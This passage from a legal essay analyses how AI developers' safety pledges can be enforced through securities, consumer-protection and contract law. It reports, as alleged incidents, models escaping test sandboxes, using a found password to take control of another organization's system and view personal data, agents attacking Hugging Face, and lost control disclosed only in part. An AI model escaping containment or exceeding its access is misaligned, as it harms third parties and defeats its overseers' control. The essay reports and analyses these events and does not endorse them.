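Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during work with an outside partner had left the tests connected to the internet (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected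 and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

Anthropic's IPO filing also listed its approach to safety among the risks. The company had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, and it warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. It also warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim that Anthropic misled them if caution costs them money. A company that wants to keep an expensive safety promise therefore has good reason to disclose the expense before selling shares.

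Mills called Anthropic's filing "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He noted that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

His complaint about grammar has some legal merit. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A reader who saw only that some people in the organization had "concerns" would not guess that the chief executive was one of them, or that he considered the danger so large. An investor could argue that this omission made the warning a half-truth. Anthropic would answer, probably successfully, that the estimate was so well known that omitting it did not change the total mix of information, and that nobody has a reliable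 way to calculate the figure.

### What strict liability adds

The registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including some sold by existing shareholders. The sale raised about $93.5 billion before fees.

Because this was an initial public offering, the safe harbor did not cover the forecasts in the prospectus. Anthropic could still use the bespeaks caution doctrine and, for its opinions, the protection in *Omnicare*. Neither would excuse a false statement of fact, and Section 11 makes the company liable even for an honest mistake.

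Suppose that an engineer's records contained clear evidence that one of the four models had tried to hide its activity from its supervisors, and that nobody preparing the prospectus saw those records. (No public evidence suggests this.) The statement that Anthropic had found no such evidence could then be false. A fraud suit would probably fail for lack of scienter, but a Section 11 suit could succeed if the error was material. Buyers would also need to have lost money, so those whose shares had risen would recover nothing.

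If such a revelation left the shares worth $63 when investors sued, those who bought at the offering price and still held their shares would have lost $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion across every share in the offering. Anthropic could reduce that figure by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other companies paid about $26 billion for unregistered, nonvoting Anthropic stock in a separate private sale. They could not sue under Section 11 over those shares. If the same error misled them, they would need a different claim, such as fraud or breach of their purchase agreements.

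Strict liability also gives outsiders a reason to check safety claims before anyone sues. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the group of banks that sold the shares. Such banks must show reasonable care to escape liability, so their lawyers have reason to ask for incident logs and test results, a kind of review that a blog post about safety doesn't get.

### Before, during and after the offering

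The same promise can receive different protection depending on when Anthropic makes it.

| When Anthropic makes the statement | Does the safe harbor apply? | What else could protect a prediction? | Main claims open to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18 November 2026, as a private company | No; it had no duty to file regular reports with the SEC | Bespeaks caution | Fraud, for people who bought shares privately |
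| In the prospectus or otherwise in connection with the offering | No; Congress excluded initial public offerings | Bespeaks caution | Section 11 for the registration statement; fraud |
| After the offering, as a reporting company | Yes, for forward-looking statements | Bespeaks caution | Fraud; Section 11 if Anthropic registers another offering and includes the statement |

Investors would base a Section 11 claim on the registration statement as it took effect on 18 November, including any changes since October. They generally have one year to sue after they discovered a misstatement or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering. A problem that Anthropic knew about in 2026 could therefore still lead to a prospectus suit in 2029.

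The end of the offering period is less clear, because the statute does not define "in connection with". Dealers must generally provide a prospectus to buyers of newly listed shares for 25 days, which here runs until mid-December. A court might treat safety promises made during those weeks as part of the offering, especially if Anthropic made them to reassure new investors. By 31 December, when the Accord's signatories must announce their roadmaps for safety controls, Anthropic would have a strong argument that the safe harbor applies, though it would still not protect a false claim that the company had already hired an auditor.

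### Do such warnings bind anyone?

A skeptic could conclude that Anthropic's warnings bind no one, since the company told investors that its products might endanger humanity, they bought the shares anyway, and it is free to continue as before. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, mocks the filing's "weasel-wording". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more serious criticism that the filing covers what AI could cost shareholders but omits most of the harm it could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover that harm.

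A company that warns of a danger is not promising to prevent it, and someone injured by an AI system cannot sue under Section 11 unless they also bought shares. Warnings can also weaken investors' claims over safety promises, because anyone who reads that Anthropic's safeguards are "incomplete" will find it harder to argue later that they expected complete ones.

But the company has to tell the truth in its warnings. Under Section 11, it also has to include the facts SEC rules require, such as the main risks of the investment. Anthropic described four escapes, and it would have taken a considerable risk if it had known of a fifth, more serious one and left it out. The obligation continues after the offering, since a new incident could make an old warning misleading when Anthropic repeats it in an annual report.

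People who never bought shares may also be able to use the warnings as evidence. In a suit over an injury, Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a danger it described to the SEC. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Judge Buchwald similarly used BHP's warnings about dam failures as a sign that safety mattered to its investors. A developer that has explained over 94 pages how a safety failure could ruin its business would struggle to persuade a judge that a false statement about its safety tests was immaterial.

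## Deception of consumers: regulators and state attorneys general

Consumer protection law fits AI safety claims better than securities law does, because the officials who enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act and similar state laws can sue without having bought or lost anything.

### The FTC's test

The FTC (1983) defined deception in a letter to Congress. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect which product they choose or how they use it.

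The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An advertisement with a false headline may therefore be deceptive even if its fine print is accurate. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed checks, usually for $3.50, with a fine-print notice that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for monthly internet service. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true. When the FTC restated its test in the Federal Register (2016), it applied the test to an advertisement's format as well as its words, which could matter for marketing that looks like a scientific paper.

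If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. But a company isn't liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency also considers the audience, so it would read an assurance to parents as an ordinary parent would, and a technical claim to hospital buyers as those buyers would.

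The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Judge Kennedy, by contrast, held that Ford's safety slogans were immaterial to investors.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim deceived anybody, only that it was likely to mislead. It also doesn't have to prove actual injury, as Fair (2019), an FTC lawyer, notes in an outline of the law. Courts have long held that it doesn't have to prove intent either, so an honest mistake can violate Section 5.

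### What the test catches

Suppose a listed AI developer puts the following sentences on the page where it sells its main model.

| Sentence | Obstacle for an investor | Position under consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts test every model", false because of a clerical error | No scienter | Deceptive if customers would care |
| "We will test every model before release", with specific warnings in a separate document | The safe harbor | No safe harbor, and few customers would see the warnings |
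| "We believe our safeguards are adequate", though nobody has tested them | The investor must identify the omitted fact and, in a fraud suit, prove scienter | Deceptive if customers would assume that tests support the belief |
| "Safety is our priority" | Puffery | Usually puffery too |

The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. However, it rejected the puffery defense of a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among other inflated claims and, in the agency's view, made them more believable. Judges in securities cases usually assess a company's slogans one at a time, so the surrounding claims seldom keep a slogan from being dismissed as puffery.

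The FTC is also slower to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. This reasoning applies poorly to AI safety, because a subscriber can tell whether a chatbot writes good emails but not whether its developer tested its ability to help with biological weapons.

The test has a serious limitation for AI, though, because a claim is material only if it is likely to affect customers' decisions about a product. A false claim about protecting unreleased models from foreign spies could matter greatly to the public but have little effect on which chatbot someone chooses for recipes. The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material helps, but it fits most naturally when the danger is to the person using the product.

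### How privacy policies became enforceable

Federal law did not require most American websites of the 1990s to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC treated the policies they did publish as claims that could be false. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a service for building web pages that had given users' personal details to marketers after saying it would not do so without permission.

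The FTC soon began to examine whether companies took reasonable steps to keep such promises. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly accidentally sent an email that displayed the addresses of all 669 subscribers to a reminder service, many of whom took its antidepressant Prozac. The FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied that it took reasonable steps to protect subscribers' information, and that its poor training and oversight made the promise deceptive. In 2002 the agency brought a similar case over Microsoft's claims about the security of its Passport sign-in service, without alleging any breach. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises secure testing could be liable for sloppy procedures even if no model has escaped.

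The FTC has also acted against a company that changed its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, told customers it would not rent out their information, rented it anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC objected both to the broken promise and to Gateway's applying the new policy to data collected under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

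When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, one critic drew an analogy close to Gateway's conduct. But Gateway's customers had already handed over their data on the old terms and could not take it back, whereas most of Anthropic's customers could leave. A customer who had paid for a year in advance because of the pause promise would be in a position more like that of Gateway's customers.

The closest parallel to signing a safety pledge is joining the US-EU Safe Harbor (unrelated to the safe harbor in securities law), a voluntary scheme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies that joined certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC has sued many companies that falsely claimed to comply with this scheme or its successor, Privacy Shield, according to Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. In 2014,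 twelve companies settled charges that they had claimed to be certified after letting their certifications lapse.

Those cases were easy to prove because anyone could look up the dates. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken the promise it made in Seoul not to deploy systems whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate.

### Facebook's two orders

The Facebook case shows that a voluntary promise can eventually become very expensive. In 2009 Facebook changed its site so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The FTC alleged that this change and several other practices were deceptive. For example, Facebook said it had checked the security of outside apps that carried its "Verified Apps" badge, but according to the FTC, it had checked them no more carefully than any others.

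Facebook paid nothing in its settlement with the FTC, which became final in 2012. But the FTC's order prohibited the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy program, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. By settling, Facebook turned its assurances into a legal duty, and violating an FTC order carries civil penalties.

In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order, partly by letting apps collect data from users' friends who thought they had restricted it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, create an independent privacy committee on its board, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify its compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement as too weak. The outside assessments had been little help, since the accounting firm PwC had reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working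 effectively.

An AI developer's first case over a false testing claim might likewise end with an order to test models as advertised but no payment. A second failure would then violate the order, and the government would no longer have to argue about how consumers had understood the claim.

### Do the White House pledges count?

In July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye applied these precedents to the pledges that seven AI companies had just made at the White House. Senior officials from each company had affirmed the pledges in public, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. Much of the wording was vague or about the future, but the commitments to test models and report their limitations were specific enough for the FTC to act on immediately. The firm argued that the FTC would consider the overall message an ordinary consumer took from the pledges, so some "wiggle room" in the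 language would not necessarily protect the companies. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

Consumers rarely read White House fact sheets or scaling policies, but that may not prevent a deception case. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, which consumers rarely read either. The comparison is imperfect, because a privacy policy governs the customer's own data. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had repeated its safety promise in an advertisement, a launch announcement or a sales pitch to businesses, whose buyers do read such things.

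Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases are settlements. The companies paid or accepted an order without a judge deciding whether the FTC's theory was right. When a company fights, the FTC can lose. LabMD, a medical laboratory, refused to settle a data security case, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because it required "reasonable" security without telling the company what to do. That case was about unfairness rather than deception, but an order to make AI models "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. A developer's precise promise would give the FTC more specific terms to use in an order.

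The FTC also has limited power to obtain refunds for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its usual route to federal court. The agency can still seek them after an administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, so intent, or something close to it, matters again. States do not face this restriction under their own laws, which is one reason they have taken the lead against AI developers.

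### Ten states against ChatGPT's safety claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The eight states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), but each sued in its own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately let each state use its own consumer fraud law, and Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Texas sued on 23 October.

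These suits are mostly about whether the product is safe for its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects to OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, its statement that safety is "core to our mission", and advertisements that present ChatGPT as a reliable helper with health care and running a farm. It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters, and that the advertisements didn't disclose that it makes mistakes.

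The eight states similarly call OpenAI's claims of safety, trustworthiness and reliability false. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also consider OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its app's age ratings of 12 or 13 and up, among other things, part of a misleading image. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska adds a claim under its law on designing online services for children.

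The mission statement alone would probably be puffery. The assurances to parents are much riskier for OpenAI because they describe a product's safety to a particular audience. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Even if that is true, the assurances could be inaccurate, since a parent might reasonably take "safe for teenagers" to mean more than "has some protections".

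Florida and the eight states also cite a voluntary commitment that OpenAI made in July 2023. OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, research into controlling AI systems smarter than people would receive 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Florida alleges that the Superalignment team, which did this work, received only 1% to 2% (Fox Business, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*).

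This pledge is unusually easy to check because it specifies a number, a baseline and a period. OpenAI could argue that the four years do not end until July 2027, although it broke up the team in May 2024. It is harder to show that anybody chose ChatGPT because of the pledge. The net impression test partly helps the states here, because under it the pledge need not have persuaded anyone on its own if it helped make OpenAI look safer than it was.

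Texas also sued Altman personally, under its deceptive trade practices law. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, and an order requiring OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. A court might well find the approval requirement excessive as a remedy for misleading advertisements. If the court imposed it, the expert could block new models as a result of a case about marketing. OpenAI told Smalley that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

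### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is closer to the subject of scaling policies. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges what OpenAI had told the public about such tests:

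- It conducted them under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing harm.

California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face. The state says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were already outside the test environment. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

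In the BP case, Judge Ellison held that an accident does not prove that a company had no system for managing risk. OpenAI could similarly argue that a well-built sandbox can still fail. That argument is weaker for a claim of "constant oversight", if OpenAI used words to that effect, because people who were watching constantly should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is less damaging unless OpenAI suggested that its public list was complete.

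OpenAI might also argue that none of this affected its customers. Xinhua reported that the company said the July incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. But California's Unfair Competition Law covers deception of the public, and the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the statements or lost money. The law also prohibits unfair and unlawful practices, and the state has added a claim of public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by the community. California could therefore win without proving that any of OpenAI's statements was false.

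The state is seeking court orders, the return of any improper gains and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. One false sentence might be a single violation, but if 100,000 Californians read it and the judge counted each reading, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation. That case went to trial, so not all the consumer precedents are settlements.

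Other states are also interested in the Hugging Face attack. Iowa's October suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and fifteen states have jointly demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any statement challenged in the Florida, Texas, California or October suits was deceptive.

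### What the FTC is looking for

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October 2026, the same day the eight states sued (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Curi's source said each demand was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary (*FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

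In these demands, the FTC is seeking evidence, not accusing either company of a false statement. Its interest in marketing materials suggests that it is at least considering a deception case, since it would have little need for them if it only wanted to find out how an agent escaped.

Such a case would also fit the agency's current policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC canceled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, reasoning that the service was not illegal merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews. But the FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI products (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). For example, it acted against Workado for advertising that its tool could detect many kinds of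 AI-written text when the company had trained it mainly on academic writing. A false claim about safety testing is more like Workado's advertising than Rytr's service.

The FTC may also use deception law against some kinds of safety work. Under a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026, a developer could violate Section 5 by secretly steering its model's answers toward goals that users do not expect (Inside Privacy, 2026). The FTC reasons that AI companies have explicitly or implicitly presented their products as accurate and objective. Ordinary errors would generally not be violations, but secretly steering a model to comply with a state law could be, and the agency suggested that federal law might override state laws that require such steering.

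If the FTC adopts this view, a developer that quietly trains its model to give poor answers about dangerous pathogens might have to disclose this. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not suffice. Having the model openly refuse to answer seems much safer legally, because the user can see that it is withholding information.

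### A lawsuit that believes the companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to block their development of AI models (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026). The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as California, but their argument is almost the reverse of a deception claim. They quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe and agree with them, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

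The groups base their case mainly on what the companies are doing, rather than on broken safety promises. They allege that AI agents are "already autonomously breaking the law" and that the companies have no reliable way to stop them. As examples, they cite unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Under this argument, a developer that kept every pledge could still lose, because the groups treat its openness about the danger as evidence that it knew about it.

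This approach avoids disputes over puffery and materiality but creates other difficulties. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court eased that requirement for organizations by letting them count staff time and other resources they diverted to fight the practice. Organizations may also have to show that a company broke the law when its agents did something nobody had told them to do, and many computer crime laws require that the offender acted knowingly. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to halt a whole industry's research under a general law about business practices.

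### Nike's free-speech defense

A developer accused of deceiving the public can argue that its safety statements are part of a political debate, where the First Amendment protects even many false statements. Nike made this argument in a dispute that began in the 1990s, when critics accused it of using sweatshops in Asia. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that the workers who made its shoes received legal wages and were protected from abuse. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike under the Unfair Competition Law. His evidence included a leaked inspection report, commissioned by Nike, that described poor conditions at a factory in Vietnam.

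Two lower courts ruled for Nike, but the California Supreme Court reversed them 4–3 in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Justice Joyce Kennard classed the statements as commercial speech because they came from a company, were aimed at actual and potential customers, and made factual claims about the company's own operations that could help its sales. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. Nike's opinions on policy, such as how far American companies should answer for conditions in foreign factories, kept full protection.

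The dissenting justices thought this was unfair to Nike, whose critics could speak freely about the same factories while the company risked liability for any mistake. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court determined whether its statements were false.

The ruling still binds California's trial courts, including the one hearing the state's case against OpenAI. Under Kennard's test, a developer's views on whether governments should slow down AI are protected, but an assurance that it tests its models in secure sandboxes probably isn't. Scaling policies contain both kinds of statement. A developer could argue that it writes these policies mainly for lawmakers and researchers, which would weaken the claim that it was addressing customers. That argument would fail if its salespeople gave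 the policy to corporate buyers.

Courts elsewhere are free to disagree with Kennard. The dissenters' worry has some support, since Nike decided after the ruling not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. An AI developer could respond to the current suits by withholding similar reports, except where a statute requires it to publish them.

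## Contract, reliance and duties to a mission

A regulator suing over deception doesn't have to show that the company owed its safety promise to anyone. Contract law lets far fewer people sue, but it can enforce the promise itself, even if the company made it sincerely. With most voluntary commitments, it is hard to identify anyone to whom the company made a promise.

### Why a policy on a website is rarely a contract

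A contract requires an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something each side gives the other in exchange) and terms definite enough for a court to apply. Anthropic's promise to pause training, which it withdrew in February 2026, was worded more firmly than most safety commitments but would probably have failed this test.

An offer invites someone to complete a bargain by accepting it. Public announcements seldom do this, but an advertisement did in the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893). A company promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed, and it had to pay a woman who did. An AI developer makes the same kind of offer when it promises $25,000 to the first person who gets past its safeguards. A developer that announces "We will pause training" does not ask readers to do anything in return, so they have no offer to accept.

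The public also gave Anthropic nothing in exchange. Customers pay and employees work, but usually in return for what their own agreements provide. Airline passengers had this problem when they sued Northwest Airlines for giving their data to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. In *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004), a federal judge in Minnesota treated the policy as a general statement rather than a contract, and noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read it. In 2005, a New York judge was more willing to treat JetBlue's privacy policy as a contract, but dismissed the case because the passengers had not lost any money.

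The terms of the pause promise were fairly definite, since Anthropic had named the security standard it would have to meet before it resumed training. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy. If a company can drop a promise whenever it likes, lawyers call the promise illusory, and it can't support a contract. In a comment on Holden Karnofsky's post about the rewrite, one critic argued similarly that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

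Even a policy that becomes a contract may not last. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them instead of laying them off, as long as nothing materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, after several months' notice. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer can end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. Anthropic could probably have withdrawn its pause promise under this rule even if the promise had been part of its employees' contracts. The employees might have objected that the notice was inadequate, because Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect.

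### When reliance can replace a bargain

Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without consideration. The standard statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The company must have made a promise, which California courts require to be clear and unambiguous. The company should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act or refrain from acting, and someone must have done so because of it. Enforcement must also be the only way to avoid injustice. Courts can limit the remedy, often to what the person lost by relying on the promise.

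Dan Cohen, a political consultant, met these requirements. In 1982 he gave two Minnesota newspapers court records about a rival candidate after reporters promised not to name him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. The Minnesota Supreme Court did not think the parties had made a contract, but in 1992 it upheld $200,000 in damages under promissory estoppel. Cohen could identify who had made the promise, what he had done because of it and what he had lost as a result, which few people who feel let down by a scaling policy could do.

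### An employee, a customer, a donor and a member of the public

A researcher might have a claim if she turned down a better-paid job because a recruiter told her that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound the company to pause. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a California appeals court held that a manager who quit his job because another company promised to hire him, and then broke its promise, could recover the future wages he had given up.

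Some critics of Anthropic's change say that people relied on the pause commitment, including in choosing their careers. The commenter who reported more than a dozen assurances from employees added that the employees had contrasted the RSP with vaguer promises not to push AI capabilities forward. They allegedly said that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it.

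Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in these complaints, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions as a result. He added that his own writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses. The commenter accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said that other employees had never described the commitment as depending on what rival companies did.

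A judge would ask for the same specifics as Karnofsky. The researcher would need the recruiter's words, the job offer she turned down and evidence that the promise decided her choice. Anthropic would argue that her reliance was unreasonable because she could have read the escape clause and the company's right to revise the policy. An assurance that its leaders would never use the clause or the right to revise would help her, if it came from someone with the authority to give it.

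Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, made the more serious accusation that the company's charter was a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. He was one of twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). If true, his claim would be closer to the secret intention in *Wharf* than to an honest change of mind. But Markov would have trouble proving a loss, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, and the growth he objected to had probably raised their value. The court never examined his account. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, refused the employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her decide the legal issues.

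A business customer could have a stronger claim. Suppose a hospital spends $2 million building its systems around a model after the developer's salesperson sends it the scaling policy and promises that the company will follow it. The promise went to an identifiable buyer, and the cost of switching to another model is measurable. The hospital's main obstacle is its purchase contract, which probably states that it is the entire agreement. Courts are reluctant to use promissory estoppel to add a promise to a written contract that already covers the subject. The hospital would also have to show how the developer's failure to pause cost it money, since the immediate result might be a better model. It could avoid most of these problems by writing the safety promise into the contract, along with a right to cancel and receive a refund.

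A donor can attach conditions to a gift, but has no general right to control a charity afterwards. Section 90 has a special rule that makes charitable pledges binding without proof that anyone relied on them, but it protects charities whose donors back out. A donor who feels betrayed by the charity needs another legal theory, and Musk tried several.

A member of the public has the weakest claim. Hardly anyone changes their plans because of a scaling policy, and a person injured in an AI accident would not have been injured by relying on one. A promise made to a government would not necessarily help them either. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants, and a warehouse burned down, allegedly because the water pressure was too low. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the warehouse's owner could not enforce the city's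 contract. An injured person would usually do better to sue for negligence and use the scaling policy as evidence of the precautions the developer thought necessary.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million, mostly through quarterly payments of $5 million and office rent. The founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain. By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed and began discussing a for-profit company.

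On 20 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent a similar assurance. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) Claimants rarely find evidence like this note, but its meaning is less plain than that of the chairman's refusal in *Wharf*, because Brockman may have been worrying about a lie he wanted to avoid telling.

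OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its intellectual property and staff there. Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024, and his amended complaint, filed that November, contained 26 claims. The table shows what happened to the main claims against OpenAI.

| Claim | Musk's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | The founders' emails from 2015 to 2019 added up to a contract | Dismissed in May 2025 |
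| Implied contract | The parties' conduct showed an agreement | Survived, but Musk gave it up in October 2025 when he had to choose between it and unjust enrichment |
| False advertising | OpenAI's public statements misled him | Dismissed in May 2025; he had helped write them |
| Fraud | Altman and Brockman promised to keep the nonprofit while planning otherwise | Allowed to go to trial, but Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
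| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI broke the conditions of his gifts | Too late, May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI and its leaders unfairly kept the benefit of his money | Too late, May 2026 |

The lack of a written agreement hurt Musk from the beginning. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without one, according to Fortune (2025). His lawyer answered that the relationship had been "built on trust". The judge later called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises.

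The charitable trust claim avoided some of these difficulties because it did not depend on a bargain. A donor creates such a trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general work, which would not create a trust. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

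The judge also held that Musk had standing. California once left the enforcement of charitable trusts to its attorney general, but she relied on newer authority, including a 2005 case in which a donor sued UCLA over how it had filled a professorship he had paid for. Donor standing is an open question, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* describes it, only in the sense that an appeals court could disagree with her.

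If Musk had proved the conditions he alleged, OpenAI might have had to restore its nonprofit structure, but it would not have owed him any particular safeguard, because those conditions were not about safety testing or pausing.

### What the verdict left undecided

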